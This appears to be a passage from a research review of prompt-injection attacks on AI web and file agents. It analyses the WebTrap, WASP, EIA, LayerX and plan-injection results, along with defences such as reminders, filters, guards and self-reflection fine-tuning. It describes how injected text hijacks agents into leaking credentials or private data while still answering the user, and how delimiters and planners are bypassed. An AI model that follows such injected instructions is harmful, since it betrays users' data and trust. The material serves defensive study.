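The Reddit goals complicate this result. Across all 42 long tasks, WebTrap started 40 hijacks and completed 30 (75 percent), while the hijacking text started 29 and completed 17 (59 percent). At the hijacking text's completion rate, about 23 of WebTrap's 40 hijacks would have finished, so roughly half of its 13 extra completions came from more starts and half from a higher completion rate. The samples are too small to be sure of this split. Even for WebTrap's end-to-end rate on these 42 tasks, Liu and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 56 to 83 percent.

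Both ratios are far higher than those in WASP, where the first o1 version completed 32 percent of the hijacks it began from page text. The hijacking text comes from WASP, so a stronger attack can't explain the higher ratios in WebTrap. WebTrap's restricted area was easier to operate and its model was newer. Both changes fit the idea that incompetence had held the earlier agents back, but the comparison can't separate their effects or rule out an effect from the longer history that the new agent kept.

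Liu and colleagues also ran every task three times. Across the three depths, WebTrap started a hijack in 62 of 72 GitLab tasks, whether the agent had one attempt or three. The number of tasks with a completed attack rose from 42 with one attempt to 58 with three. If each started hijack had an independent 68 percent chance of reaching its goal, three attempts would succeed at least once in about 60 of the 62 tasks. The observed 58 is close to that, so most of WebTrap's lapses look like chance failures in a single run rather than the result of a task feature that always stops the agent. Jia and colleagues found that chance plays a similar role in the reasoning that follows an injection.

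Repetition helped the hijacking text much less, raising its completed tasks from 27 to 32 of the 44 in which at least one hijack began. Some tasks may have prevented completion on every attempt, or agents may have ignored the text on later attempts.

Other models from 2025 varied widely under WebTrap. Gemini 2.5 Flash began a hijack in every task and completed the injected goal in half of them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 completed 95 percent of the hijacks it began, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B completed 92 percent, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air completed all of them. If these figures count the best of three attempts per task, the ratios for a single run would be lower.

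The researchers also tried the attack on an agent that browses folders and files. In each of 20 tasks, the attacker's goal was for the agent to find a sensitive file and email its contents to the attacker. In single runs, the agent began a hijack in 40 percent of tasks and completed the goal in 25 percent, so it completed 63 percent of the hijacks it began. None of the four other attacks led to a completed goal. To complete the goal, the agent had to use email, which the user's task never required.

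### Whether the user still gets an answer

A hijack is hardest to notice when the agent completes both the attacker's goal and the user's. Separate success rates for the two goals can't show how often that happens, because the successes may come from different runs, so Liu and colleagues sorted every run into four outcomes. Each row below gives percentages of 126 runs, three for each of the 42 GitLab and Reddit tasks at that depth.

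| Tasks | Attack | Both goals | Attack only | User's task only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | WebTrap | 47.62% | 9.52% | 33.33% | 9.52% |
| Long | Hijacking text | 17.46% | 8.73% | 34.13% | 39.68% |
| Medium | WebTrap | 23.81% | 26.19% | 25.40% | 24.60% |
| Medium | Hijacking text | 6.35% | 3.17% | 69.05% | 21.43% |

In nearly half of the long runs under WebTrap, the agent did what the attacker wanted and still gave the user a correct answer. This happened in 60 of the 72 runs in which the attack succeeded, and a user who checked only the answer would have missed the attack in all 60.

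That pattern did not hold on the medium tasks. The attack succeeded in 63 runs, and the agent completed the user's task in only 30 of them. On medium GitLab tasks, single runs under WebTrap completed 41.67 percent of user tasks, compared with 91.67 percent without an injection. Failures this frequent are likely to draw attention to the attack.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the agent had more trouble recovering on medium tasks because it was less reliable on them to begin with. This explanation is weak, because without an injection the agent completed 22 of 24 medium tasks and 23 of 24 long ones. Given three attempts, it completed every medium task without an injection but only 45.83 percent of them under WebTrap.

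Injected text can also make an agent fail the user's task without hijacking the agent. Another attack in the comparison, which gradually shifts the topic toward its goal, started a hijack in only 1 of the 24 medium GitLab tasks, yet the agent completed only 10 of the user's tasks. A drop in utility is therefore poor evidence that the agent worked on the injected goal, and some of WebTrap's damage on the medium tasks may have the same unknown cause.

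Hijacked runs took about 6.7 more steps than unaffected runs, both under WebTrap and with the hijacking text. Under WebTrap, hijacked runs averaged 16.64 steps and unaffected runs 9.92, and the first hijacked step came at step 5.5 on average. With the hijacking text, hijacked runs averaged 15.12 steps and unaffected runs 8.44, and the first hijacked step came at step 5.6. Liu and colleagues describe WebTrap's hijacks as longer and more sustained. Its hijacked runs were 1.5 steps longer than those with the hijacking text, but so were its unaffected runs, so the step counts give no sign that the hijacks themselves lasted longer.

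They also report that the agent "finished" 88 percent of its hijacked runs under WebTrap and 82 percent under the hijacking text. Finishing seems to mean only that the agent ended the run with an answer. Liu and colleagues point out that an agent whose abilities had collapsed could also submit an answer at random.

### Momentum, doubt and cause

Liu and colleagues propose that an agent continues once it has begun because long navigation makes it more likely to carry on as before and less able to judge whether it is on the right path. They tested both ideas in the file browser, not on web pages, by giving the agent ready-made histories of different lengths. True histories followed the correct route to the file the user wanted, while false histories had turned into a wrong branch.

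Action inertia, the probability that the agent continues along the path in its history, generally rose with depth for both true and false histories. Judgment ability, the agent's success at recognising whether the path so far is correct, fell with depth when the history was true, because the agent increasingly mistook a correct route for a wrong one. It rose when the history was false, which Liu and colleagues attribute to file names that become more distinctive deeper in the tree.

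The rise in inertia along true histories is expected, because an agent on the correct path should continue. The false histories are more informative because in them the agent persisted in a mistake. However, depth changed more than the length of the history, including the names and options the agent saw.

The judgment results may show only that the agent became more likely to call any long path wrong, not that it lost its ability to tell right paths from wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent accepts 90 percent of true paths and 60 percent of false ones near the start, but 70 and 40 percent farther along. Its accuracy drops from 90 to 70 percent on true paths and rises from 40 to 60 percent on false ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so the agent distinguishes the paths about as well as before but rejects more of both kinds.

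Greater suspicion is also hard to reconcile with greater inertia. An agent that follows a path it doubts might lack a better option, or its stated judgment might have little influence on its actions. Liu and colleagues argue that doubt leaves the agent open to new directions from an injected text. That could help to explain how a hijack begins, but the same doubt should also make the agent question the attacker's route once it starts following it.

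Neither test contained an injection. To show that inertia sustains a hijack, researchers would have to change the history while keeping the current page and the injected text the same. They could, for example, replace the hijacked steps with an equal number of neutral ones and see whether the agent still completed the injected goal. The reported rise in attack success with depth doesn't isolate the effect of history. On GitLab tasks, WebTrap's completed attacks rose from 12 to 14 to 16 of 24 as the route grew longer, but each increase was only two tasks, and the longer routes also used different pages.

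A simple model makes the claim about inertia easier to test. Suppose a hijacked agent has a fixed probability q of staying with the injected goal at each step. It then completes a goal of k steps with probability

P(completed) = qᵏ

If a hijack takes about seven steps to reach its goal and two thirds of hijacks get there, then q, the chance that a hijack continues from one step to the next, is about 0.94. At that rate, a hijacked agent would complete only 31 percent of goals that take 20 steps. If inertia builds up, q should rise with each hijacked step, and agents should complete more of these long goals. Testing this requires knowing the step at which each hijack lapses, but Liu and colleagues report only the step at which it begins.

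An experiment on the long GitLab tasks gives more direct evidence about cause. The researchers removed one of the three injected texts at a time. In single runs without the first text, the agent began 8 of 24 hijacks, down from 23, and completed all 8. Without the second, it began 9 and completed all 9. If the early texts mainly built up momentum that carried the agent to the end, more of the hijacks it began should have lapsed without them, but none did.

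The early texts therefore seem to matter most for getting the agent to accept the injected goal. The evidence is not conclusive, because the few hijacks that began without them may have come from the easiest tasks. With the last text removed, 4 hijacks began and 3 were completed.

The agent finished 75 percent of user tasks under the complete attack, but only 12.5 percent without the first text, 16.67 percent without the second and none without the last. A diverted agent does not reliably return to the user's task, and the high share of runs that completed both the user's goal and the attacker's depended on every part of the attack.

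### When the instruction stays in view

Under WebTrap, about three in ten of the hijacks that began on the long GitLab tasks later lapsed, even though Liu and colleagues' agent kept past observations in its history.

Two other attacks in the comparison put the instruction into a web address, where it reappears at every step after the agent clicks the link. Both did poorly, which suggests that repeated exposure alone is not enough to make a hijack persist. On the long GitLab tasks, the version that named the user's task started 4 hijacks and completed none, while the general version started 6 and completed 3. Neither version completed any on the medium and short GitLab tasks.

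Most of these failures occurred before repetition could have any effect, because the agents rarely clicked the links. The 10 hijacks that did begin are better evidence of how long a hijack lasts, and 7 of them lapsed even though the attack was designed to keep the instruction in view. WASP reports a similar result. In the design that always showed the current address, GPT-4o with screenshots began 26 hijacks by following links and abandoned or failed 23. Some of those failures came from clumsiness, so they don't prove that the agent had stopped pursuing the injected goal.

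WebTrap's reported advantage lies in how its text relates to the user's task, not in how often the agent sees it. The strongest test of that idea would remove only the claim that the injected goal is a prerequisite, keeping the number, length and position of the texts the same. The experiment with missing texts changed all of these at once. Reminders of the user's goal, covered in a later section, reduced completed hijacks much more than they reduced hijacks that had only begun, so an agent can start pursuing the attacker's goal and then abandon it.

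### One-step leaks and commercial agents

A hijack has little time to lapse when the injected goal takes only one action. In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2025) studied web pages that trick an agent into typing personal information, such as a name or an email address, into a field the attacker has added. They tested SeeAct, a web agent that describes its next action and then matches it to an element on the page. The tests covered 177 steps from tasks on saved copies of real websites. With GPT-4V, a 2023 model from OpenAI, the most effective version of the attack captured the information in 70 percent of steps.

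Liao and colleagues then checked whether the agent's next action was correct, meaning that it matched either what the agent would have done without the attack or any step the user's task still required. The share of steps with both a leak and a correct next action was almost the same as the share with a leak, so the agent nearly always carried on with its task after a leak.

Little prevented the agent from continuing the user's task after the leak. The page sent off the information automatically and then removed the added field, and the agent's record contained only the step of typing the requested detail into a form. As far as the agent could tell, it had never left the user's task. These tests covered one action after the leak on a saved page, so they don't measure how many agents would have finished a live task.

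Attacks that leave the user's task running also work on commercial agents outside the browser. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) report 479 confirmed cases on Claude Code and Codex. They selected these cases for success, so the cases don't show how often such attacks succeed.

Browsers already on the market have also completed injected goals. In June 2026 LayerX, a browser security company, published a demonstration using a web page with a puzzle that rewards wrong answers, styled after the video game *BioShock*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, LayerX tried the technique on six AI browsers and browser extensions, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. All six copied a user's login credentials and sent them to the attacker.

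According to LayerX, an agent that believes it is in a game stops treating its actions as having real consequences. WebTrap instead adds a false requirement to the user's task, without changing how the agent understands its situation. Neither attack presents the agent with an open choice between obeying the user and obeying a stranger. However, LayerX's demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of the fiction. The agents might have followed the page's rules just as readily if the page had presented them as steps in an ordinary form.

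LayerX sells browser protection, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Six successes with one technique show that shipped products could complete a harmful injected goal in mid-2026, but they don't give a success rate that can be compared with the results from WASP or WebTrap.

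## Reminders, filters and training that interrupt a hijack

Developers can try to interrupt a hijack by adding a reminder of the user's goal to the model's input, by deleting suspicious text from each page, or by retraining the model. An undefended agent chooses its next action from the input xₜ = (gᵤ, hₜ₋₁, oₜ), which holds the user's goal, the interaction history and the current page. If m is a reminder and F is a filter, the input becomes:

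reminder given once: xₜ = (gᵤ + m, hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

reminder at every step: xₜ = (gᵤ + m, hₜ₋₁, oₜ + m)

filter: xₜ = (gᵤ, hₜ₋₁, F(oₜ))

Retraining leaves the input alone and changes the model's weights, so the model assigns different probabilities to the same actions.

A reminder leaves the injected text in the history, where it can influence every later step. A filter can delete the text before the page enters the history, so the deleted text can't influence later steps. But if the filter checks only new pages, any injected text it misses stays in the history and isn't checked again.

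### How the reminders and filters work

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of reminder against WebTrap, their attack that presents the injected goal as a prerequisite for the user's task. The system reminder adds fixed text to the agent's standing instructions, directing it to ignore injected content and concentrate on the user's task. The per-step reminder repeats similar text in the user's message and after every tool result. Goal reinforcement also follows every tool result, but software writes new text each time from the user's task and the current page. This text identifies only the original task as trustworthy.

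*Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a form of goal reinforcement that copies the structure of an attack. Attackers and defenders both want the model to drop one instruction and follow another, so the defence puts the user's instruction where the attacker's would go, after the untrusted text. In 2,000 tests on questions about a retrieved document, the version based on "ignore" attacks cut the success rates of five kinds of injection on three small open models from between 11 and 100 percent to 4.1 percent or less. When there was no injection, the models answered slightly more questions correctly with the defence than without it.

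The position of a reminder seems to matter. In the same tests, restating the user's instruction after the document usually worked much better than placing a warning before it. An attack on Llama 3 that combined several techniques succeeded 63 percent of the time with the warning and 21 percent with the restatement. This suggests that a per-step reminder would help more than a system reminder, which the growing history pushes further from the current page. However, the models in these tests responded only once, to a single document, and did not have to navigate.

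The filters use segment removal, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) studied in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* They split a document into sentences, run a detector on each one, and rejoin the sentences it classifies as clean. With small detectors trained for the purpose, the method removed 80 to 100 percent of injected instructions, depending on the detector, the attack and where the instruction appeared in the document.

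Liu and colleagues tried two versions of the filter on their agent. The gated filter first judges the whole page and examines its segments only if the page looks harmful, while the direct filter examines the segments of every page. In both versions, the detector was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the same model that controlled the agent. Checking each segment with such a large model makes the direct filter particularly slow and expensive.

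### Lapses on long web tasks

The table gives the results on the 24 long GitLab tasks, with one attempt per task. The completion ratio follows from the published rates.

| Defence | Intermediate success | End-to-end success | Completion ratio | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.83% | 66.67% | 70% (16 of 23) | 75.00% |
| System reminder | 91.67% | 29.17% | 32% (7 of 22) | 58.33% |
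| Per-step reminder | 91.67% | 12.50% | 14% (3 of 22) | 58.33% |
| Goal reinforcement | 100.00% | 12.50% | 13% (3 of 24) | 50.00% |
| Gated filter | 58.33% | 4.17% | 7% (1 of 14) | 50.00% |
| Direct filter | 37.50% | 4.17% | 11% (1 of 9) | 58.33% |

Reminders hardly changed how often a hijack began, but they made most hijacks lapse. With a per-step reminder, 22 hijacks began and 19 lapsed, while without a defence, 23 began and 7 lapsed. The per-step reminder allowed 3 completions in 24 runs, compared with 7 for the system reminder. The results on position would suggest a difference in this direction, but one this small could easily be chance.

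One possible explanation is that WebTrap's early text doesn't present the attacker's goal as conflicting with the user's. An agent that treats the detour as part of the user's task can obey the reminder and still follow the attacker's instructions. The conflict may become obvious only when the agent reaches a page where it must create an access token or change a permission.

Filters prevented many hijacks from starting. With the direct filter, 9 hijacks started and 1 reached its goal. At the 70 percent completion rate seen without a defence, about 6 of the 9 would have reached their goal. So of the 15 completions the filter prevented, roughly 10 were prevented because fewer hijacks started, and the other 5 because a larger share of those that started lapsed.

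It is less clear why hijacks lapsed after getting past a filter. The filter may have missed an early injected text and caught a later one. It also examined the pages in the restricted area and might have deleted text there that the agent needed to complete the injected goal.

Lapses under the system reminder also look less random than lapses without a defence. When Liu and colleagues gave the undefended agent three attempts at each task, the number of tasks with a completed attack rose from 16 to 22, about what would be expected if the attempts were independent. With the system reminder, it rose only from 7 to 9, compared with about 15 expected from independent attempts. The reminder seems to have reliably stopped the hijack on some tasks and repeatedly failed on others.

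An agent that abandons the attacker's goal doesn't always recover. Under goal reinforcement, all 24 runs included a hijack, 3 reached the attacker's goal and 12 completed the user's task, so at least 9 achieved neither. The same calculation gives at least 7 such runs with the per-step reminder, 11 with the gated filter and 9 with the direct filter. Without a defence, only about 10 percent of the long GitLab and Reddit runs achieved neither goal. After abandoning the attacker's goal, the agent may be several pages from where it left the user's task, or may have lost track of what it was looking for.

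Liu and colleagues conclude that every defence except the system reminder reduced attacks but also hurt performance on the user's task. But in single attempts, the system reminder lowered the number of completed user tasks from 18 to 14, the same drop as with the per-step reminder. The sample is too small for any single defence's loss to be statistically clear. Even the largest drop, from 18 to 12, gives a p-value of about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test. The results also don't show whether the defences made the tasks harder or the agent got lost after a hijack was interrupted. Running the defended agent on pages without injections would help to distinguish these explanations.

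### The same defences on files

Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on their file-browsing agent, with one attempt at each of the 20 tasks.

| Defence | Intermediate success | End-to-end success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| System reminder | 95% | 20% | 65% |
| Per-step reminder | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| Goal reinforcement | 95% | 5% | 25% |
| Gated or direct filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |

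With either filter in place, no attack succeeded, but the agent also failed every user task. It had completed 19 of 20 tasks without an injection or a defence. The attacks may therefore have failed because the agent could no longer complete tasks, as with the "security through incompetence" seen in WASP, so the result is not evidence that the filters recognised the injected text.

The filters may have mistaken ordinary file listings for attacks. Chen and colleagues found this kind of error in 2025 when they tested detectors on unfamiliar documents. One detector wrongly flagged none of the clean documents from the set it was trained on but 12 percent of those from another set, and a weaker detector flagged 27 percent. Less fluent documents caused more false alarms, and folder listings don't read fluently. Still, Liu and colleagues used a much larger general-purpose model as their detector,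 and they don't report what it removed.

False alarms do more damage when an agent is navigating than when it is answering questions. In the 2025 tests, removing flagged sentences barely changed the accuracy of the models' answers, because a document can lose a sentence and still contain the answer. A navigating agent needs one particular link or folder at each step. If a filter had a 10 percent chance of deleting the one it needed on each of ten pages, all ten would survive in only 35 percent of runs. Even at that error rate, 20 failures in a row would be very unlikely, so the filters must have interfered with the file agent far more heavily.

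The common finding from web tasks, that reminders act after a hijack has begun, may depend on the environment. Here, the per-step reminder cut the number of hijacks that began from 8 to 1, while the system reminder and goal reinforcement raised it to 19. The system reminder also raised completed user tasks from 8 to 13, so the agent may have got further and met more of the injected text. That doesn't explain the increase in hijacks under goal reinforcement, which reduced completed user tasks to 5.

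A guard trained on web pages might avoid some of these errors. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one on about 177,000 examples. For many of these, they made two versions of the same page, one with an attack and one with harmless text added in the same kind of place, so that the guard could not just learn to flag anything inserted. The guard examines both the screenshot and the page's code while the agent is working, and classifies the whole page instead of deleting sentences. Cao and colleagues report nearly perfect detection on unfamiliar test sets and few false alarms.

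General-purpose models had more trouble with false alarms in the same study. On the WARD test set, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 98.6 percent of the attacks, but about 15 percent of its alarms were false. The harmless text in this set resembles an injection more closely than most web pages do, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But injections are much rarer on the web, so a larger share of a guard's alarms there would be false.

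### Training on the step where an injection appears

Reminders and filters have to work on every run, while retraining is meant to change how the model itself responds. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a method that trains tool-calling agents on their own mistakes, but they have not yet tested it on web agents.

The method starts with recordings of 402 user tasks that an expert agent completed correctly, such as booking hotels or sending email. Software adds injected instructions to nearly 38 percent of the tool results. The expert's actions remain correct because the user's goal hasn't changed. At each step, the researchers also sample three possible next actions from the model they intend to train, some of which follow the injection.

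Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares these actions with the expert's and writes a reflection in three parts. It restates the user's goal, identifies the injection and why it is malicious, and explains why the expert's action is better, including what could happen if the agent obeyed the attacker. The training example consists of the history up to that step, the reflection and the correct action. With H for the history, C for the reflection and a for the action, training minimises

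L = −log P(C | H) − log P(a | H, C)

The first term trains the model to write the reflection from the history alone, without being told where the injection is. The second trains it to choose the correct action after that reflection.

In one example, the user asked the agent to save an article and then list the saved files. The file list contained an injected instruction to create a folder in a protected system directory. One of the model's three actions created the folder, another asked the user whether to create it, and the third reported the finished work but described creating the folder as a remaining step. According to the reflection, all three were wrong, because even asking the user about the folder treats the injected instruction as legitimate. The correct action was to report that the article had been saved.

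The history H contains only the expert's earlier actions. An old injection can remain in H, so the method trains the model to resist it by continuing the user's task while injected text is still in the input. But no training history includes several steps already taken for an attacker, so the method doesn't directly train the agent to recover from a hijack.

Wang and colleagues tested three models on AgentDojo, using the benchmark's standard attack.

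| Model | Attack success, before → after | User tasks without injection | User tasks under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.59% → 1.26% | 27.84% → 37.11% | 23.08% → 29.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.97% → 1.05% | 60.82% → 51.55% | 50.47% → 46.68% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.85% → 0.84% | 57.73% → 50.52% | 50.58% → 49.21% |

Training made all three models much harder to hijack, but its effect on how well they completed user tasks differed. Llama completed more of them, possibly because it had been weak at using tools and learned from the expert's recordings. The Qwen models, which were better to begin with, had success rates 7 to 9 percentage points lower on tasks without an injection. Although Llama improved on average, its success rate on messaging tasks without an injection fell from 52 to 33 percent.

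During the test, the Qwen models received an extra instruction to write the three-part reflection. That instruction alone reduced the untrained Qwen3-8B's attack success rate only from 16.97 to 14.75 percent, so it can't explain most of the improvement. The trained model still relied on the written reflection, and its attack success rate rose from 1.05 to 14.33 percent when Wang and colleagues switched off its reasoning. It also reasoned more briefly than the original model, averaging 370 tokens (short pieces of text) per response instead of 452.

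### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence that scores well against a fixed attack can fail once an attacker adapts to it. Liu and colleagues report results for the reminders and filters only against WebTrap itself, not against versions tailored to each defence, so their end-to-end rates could make all five defences look more effective than they are. Chen and colleagues tested segment removal only against fixed attacks. They also tested goal reinforcement against automatically optimised text, which succeeded in 12 to 16 percent of cases against the "ignore" version of the defence, but they don't describe optimising the text to get around the defence.

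A guard reads the same untrusted page as the agent, so an attacker can use an injection to try to influence the guard's verdict too. Cao and colleagues trained their guard, WARD, against an attacker that adapts to it. They report that WARD remains robust to adaptive attacks, including ones aimed at the guard itself.

Wang and colleagues trained a separate attacker for each model they tested. On 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark for tool-calling agents that mainly tests single steps, the final attack success rate was 98.5 percent for the original Llama-3.1-8B and 17.5 percent for the retrained version. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 59.5 to 17.0 percent. When the part of the reflection that analyses the model's mistakes was removed, the rate was 65 percent, no better than with no defence, even though the model still restated the user's goal and identified the injection.

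A defence can do well on a fixed test and still fail often against an adaptive attacker. Meta SecAlign, an earlier defence, trains a model to prefer safe responses. Its version of Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 0.95 percent on the fixed AgentDojo test, slightly lower than that of the model trained by self-reflection. Against an adaptive attacker on InjecAgent, its rate reached 69.5 percent.

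## Instructions inserted into the agent's plan

A filter deletes suspicious text from new pages but doesn't examine the agent's own plan. In June 2025, Patlan and colleagues at Princeton University studied an attack that exploits this gap, which they call "plan injection". Somebody adds steps to the plan after the agent has written it, and the agent keeps working from the altered version.

### Why a plan carries instructions well

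Suppose the agent in the kettle example plans to search, compare prices, check delivery and pay, and somebody adds a harmless step to write down the kettle's colour. The added step is now unfinished work, whereas the same request in a review would be one sentence among thousands in the interaction history. Agent-E's planner compares its progress with the plan after every subtask, so it should return to the added step until the navigator has done it or the planner has revised the plan. A plan in plain text also doesn't show who wrote each line, so the planner can easily mistake the added step for one of its own.

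The repeated comparison matters because a plan that only sits in the history may soon lose its influence. Mehta and Datta (2026) tested this in *Plans Fade Fast*, using text-based household tasks rather than a browser. They replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange in which the agent had stated its plan, then compared the model's internal activations just before each new action. For Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, the average difference over 80 tasks was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means no difference. The plan may still have been available to the model after this drop, since the agent's later reasoning could repeat parts of it in both versions. In 15 tasks with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, the difference instead grew during the run, to about 0.13.

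An agent can fail to carry out a plan that it still has in view. When Mehta and Datta cut the history to the four latest messages, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 22.0 percent of runs, compared with 56.7 percent with the full history. When they kept the plan along with those four messages, the rate was 20.7 percent. An injected step could fail for the same reason if it stays in the plan but the agent has lost the information needed to carry it out.

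### Which part of the input each attack alters

Patlan and colleagues write the planner's input in session i at step t as

cᵢ,ₜ = (pᵢ, dᵢ,ₜ, k, hᵢ,ₜ, Pᵢ)

Here p is the user's task; d is outside data, such as the current page; k is fixed knowledge, including the system's standing instructions; h is the interaction history; and P is the plan. The plan has no step subscript because it stays in place while the page and the history change, although the planner can still revise it. An attack adds text δ, of limited length, to one of these components.

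| Attack | Altered input | What the attacker writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | (p + δ, d, k, h, P) | The user's request |
| Indirect prompt injection | (p, d + δ, k, h, P) | A web page or other outside source |
| Memory injection | (p, d, k, h + δ, P) | The stored history |
| Plan injection | (p, d, k, h, P + δ) | The stored plan |

The version of Browser-use in the study had no separate plan, so Patlan and colleagues altered its stored history instead. Their results for Browser-use therefore measure memory injection rather than plan injection. The results also may not apply to the current software, since Pydantic, which publishes tools for building agents, lists planning among Browser-use's settings.

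### One altered plan against many altered pages

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, controlled Browser-use and served as Agent-E's planner. The smaller GPT-4o-mini operated the browser for Agent-E.

Patlan and colleagues built two benchmarks. One, the Plan Injection Benchmark, tests only Agent-E. It covers four kinds of attacker goal: a wrong answer to a factual question, a chosen opinion, an advertisement, and the disclosure of private data to an outside site. Each kind has 15 samples, and the researchers ran each sample five times.

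WebVoyager-Privacy tests both agents on 45 tasks, five from each of nine domains in WebVoyager, a collection of tasks on real websites. The injected goal is always to send the user's name, date of birth and address to an untrusted site. A language model wrote each injection to fit the agent's task, current data and history.

On these 45 tasks, the researchers compared injecting the goal into one retrieved page, into every retrieved page, and into the first plan, which they altered once. Without defences, page injections and alterations of stored context each succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on both agents. At those rates, an attacker who could already plant text on a page would gain little by also altering the plan.

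Patlan and colleagues then added two defences. The delimiter defence wraps retrieved content in tags, with a note to the model that everything inside them is data, not instructions. The security prompt adds rules against misusing tools to the agent's standing instructions. Together they sharply reduced how often page injections succeeded on Agent-E, whether the text appeared on one page or on all of them. But the altered plan still succeeded 46 percent of the time, and altered history succeeded up to 63 percent of the time on Browser-use.

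The delimiters fail here because the software puts them only around retrieved content. Text in the plan never passes through retrieval, so it reaches the model outside the delimiters, where instructions normally appear. The security prompt covers more cases because a rule against sending private data to strangers applies wherever the instruction came from. That may be why the rates fell from above 80 percent to 46 and 63 percent.

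Repetition can't explain why injections in the plan work better. An altered plan is in the model's input at every planning step, but in the every-page condition the injection also appeared repeatedly, and the defences still worked. The comparison doesn't show whether altering the plan works because the model treats the plan as its own decision or only because the plan lies outside the tags. Researchers could test this by placing the same text outside the tags but not in the plan, or by tagging the plan as well.

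Agents that handle cryptocurrency show a similar pattern. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested agents on more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attack cases, and found that prompt-based defences were insufficient once an attacker had corrupted the stored context. The related *Context Manipulation Attacks on Web3 Agents* found that delimiters and injection detectors helped to a limited extent, while fine-tuning made the model more robust.

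### How well the added step fits the user's task

Patlan and colleagues tested three types of injection that differ in how closely they fit the user's task. An unrelated injection states the attacker's goal without connecting it to the task. A task-aligned injection connects the goal to the task's subject. A context-chained injection adds intermediate steps before the goal, so that each step seems to follow from the last and the goal seems like a natural continuation.

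| Benchmark and goal | Agent | Task-aligned | Context-chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan Injection Benchmark, opinion | Agent-E | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Plan Injection Benchmark, advertisement | Agent-E | 78.7% | Not tested |
| Plan Injection Benchmark, fact | Agent-E | 18.7% | Not tested |
| Plan Injection Benchmark, private data | Agent-E | 35.6% | 53.3% |
| WebVoyager-Privacy, private data | Agent-E | 20.6% | 46% |
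| WebVoyager-Privacy, private data | Browser-use, altered history | 31% | 63% |

Injections succeeded in 71 of 75 runs on opinion tasks and 14 of 75 on factual tasks, a gap of 76 percentage points. Even unrelated injections changed the agent's stated opinion in 70.7 percent of runs, but they never made it give a wrong fact. Both goals need only a sentence in the final answer, so the length of the hijack can't explain the gap. Patlan and colleagues attribute it to the constraints that facts impose. A page can contradict a false claim about population, and GPT-4o could probably answer many of the factual questions from its training, but the question of which product has been the most influential has no correct answer.

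Disclosing private data takes several actions in the browser, which gives the hijack more chances to lapse. The rate for context-chained injections was 53.3 percent on the Plan Injection Benchmark and 46 percent on WebVoyager-Privacy. For task-aligned injections, the rates were 35.6 and 20.6 percent, respectively. The benchmarks use different user tasks and methods of writing injections. Patlan and colleagues mention the two defences only in connection with WebVoyager-Privacy, so defences could also account for part of the gap.

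Some of these rates don't match the stated numbers of runs. No whole number of successes in 75 runs gives 35.6 percent, although 16 in 45 does. The 20.6 percent rate also doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 45 WebVoyager tasks. The researchers may have repeated or excluded some runs. If each WebVoyager rate is based on about 45 runs, its margin of error is about plus or minus 14 percentage points, so the difference between the two benchmarks on context-chained injections may be due to chance.

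The "17.7% increase" that Patlan and colleagues credit to context-chaining is a difference of 17.7 percentage points, between success rates of 35.6% and 53.3%, which makes the relative increase about 50%. In the full paper's abstract, they say that plan injections succeed up to three times as often as comparable prompt-based attacks, but in the workshop abstract they use the same multiple to compare task-aligned injections with unrelated ones.

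To explain why fit matters, Patlan and colleagues used numerical representations of meaning to measure how similar the injections were to the user's tasks and the attacker's goals. Context-chained injections matched the user's task fairly closely and the attacker's goal closely. The comparison covered only nine tasks, the first fifth of the WebVoyager tasks. Context-chained injections also contain more steps than the others, so the tests don't separate the effect of a better fit from that of a longer, more detailed plan.

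### The planner's check against the user's request

Agent-E's planner compares the steps in its plan with the user's original request and rejects clear mismatches. On the Plan Injection Benchmark, no unrelated injection led Agent-E to disclose private data. Browser-use had no such check, and unrelated injections into its history succeeded 19 percent of the time on WebVoyager-Privacy.

Agent-E also had lower rates than Browser-use with the other two kinds of injection. Patlan and colleagues attribute this to Agent-E's division between planner and navigator. That is plausible, but the attacks altered a plan in one agent and a history in the other, which might also explain the difference. With about 45 runs for each agent, a gap between 46 and 63 percent could also be due to chance.

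The check is weak because the planner evaluates only whether a step could serve the user's request, not where the step came from. In a context-chained injection, each step has an apparent reason, and the earlier steps make the harmful one look justified. The planner also treats the plan as one it wrote itself.

*PlanGuard* (2026) uses a separate planner that receives only the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. The planner produces a reference set of actions, and software compares each action the agent attempts with that set. Because models word the same action in different ways, a language model then judges whether an action that doesn't match still fits the user's intent. Outside text can't reach the planner, so a change to the main agent's plan wouldn't change the reference set. However, the judging model also receives the agent's reasoning for the action, and a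 justification taken from a corrupted plan could lead it to approve an action the user didn't intend.

Checking actions against a plan written in advance can also flag legitimate behaviour. *ActGuard* (2026) argues that later actions depend on what the agent discovers, so an initial plan drifts away from the real task even without interference. It instead has the agent predict, at each step, which tools it might plausibly use next, and compares the next action with that prediction. This suits agents with many specialised tools, but a browser agent clicks and types whether it is buying a kettle or giving away an address, so the tool's name would reveal little about what the action is for. The agent also bases its predictions on a history that an attacker may have corrupted.

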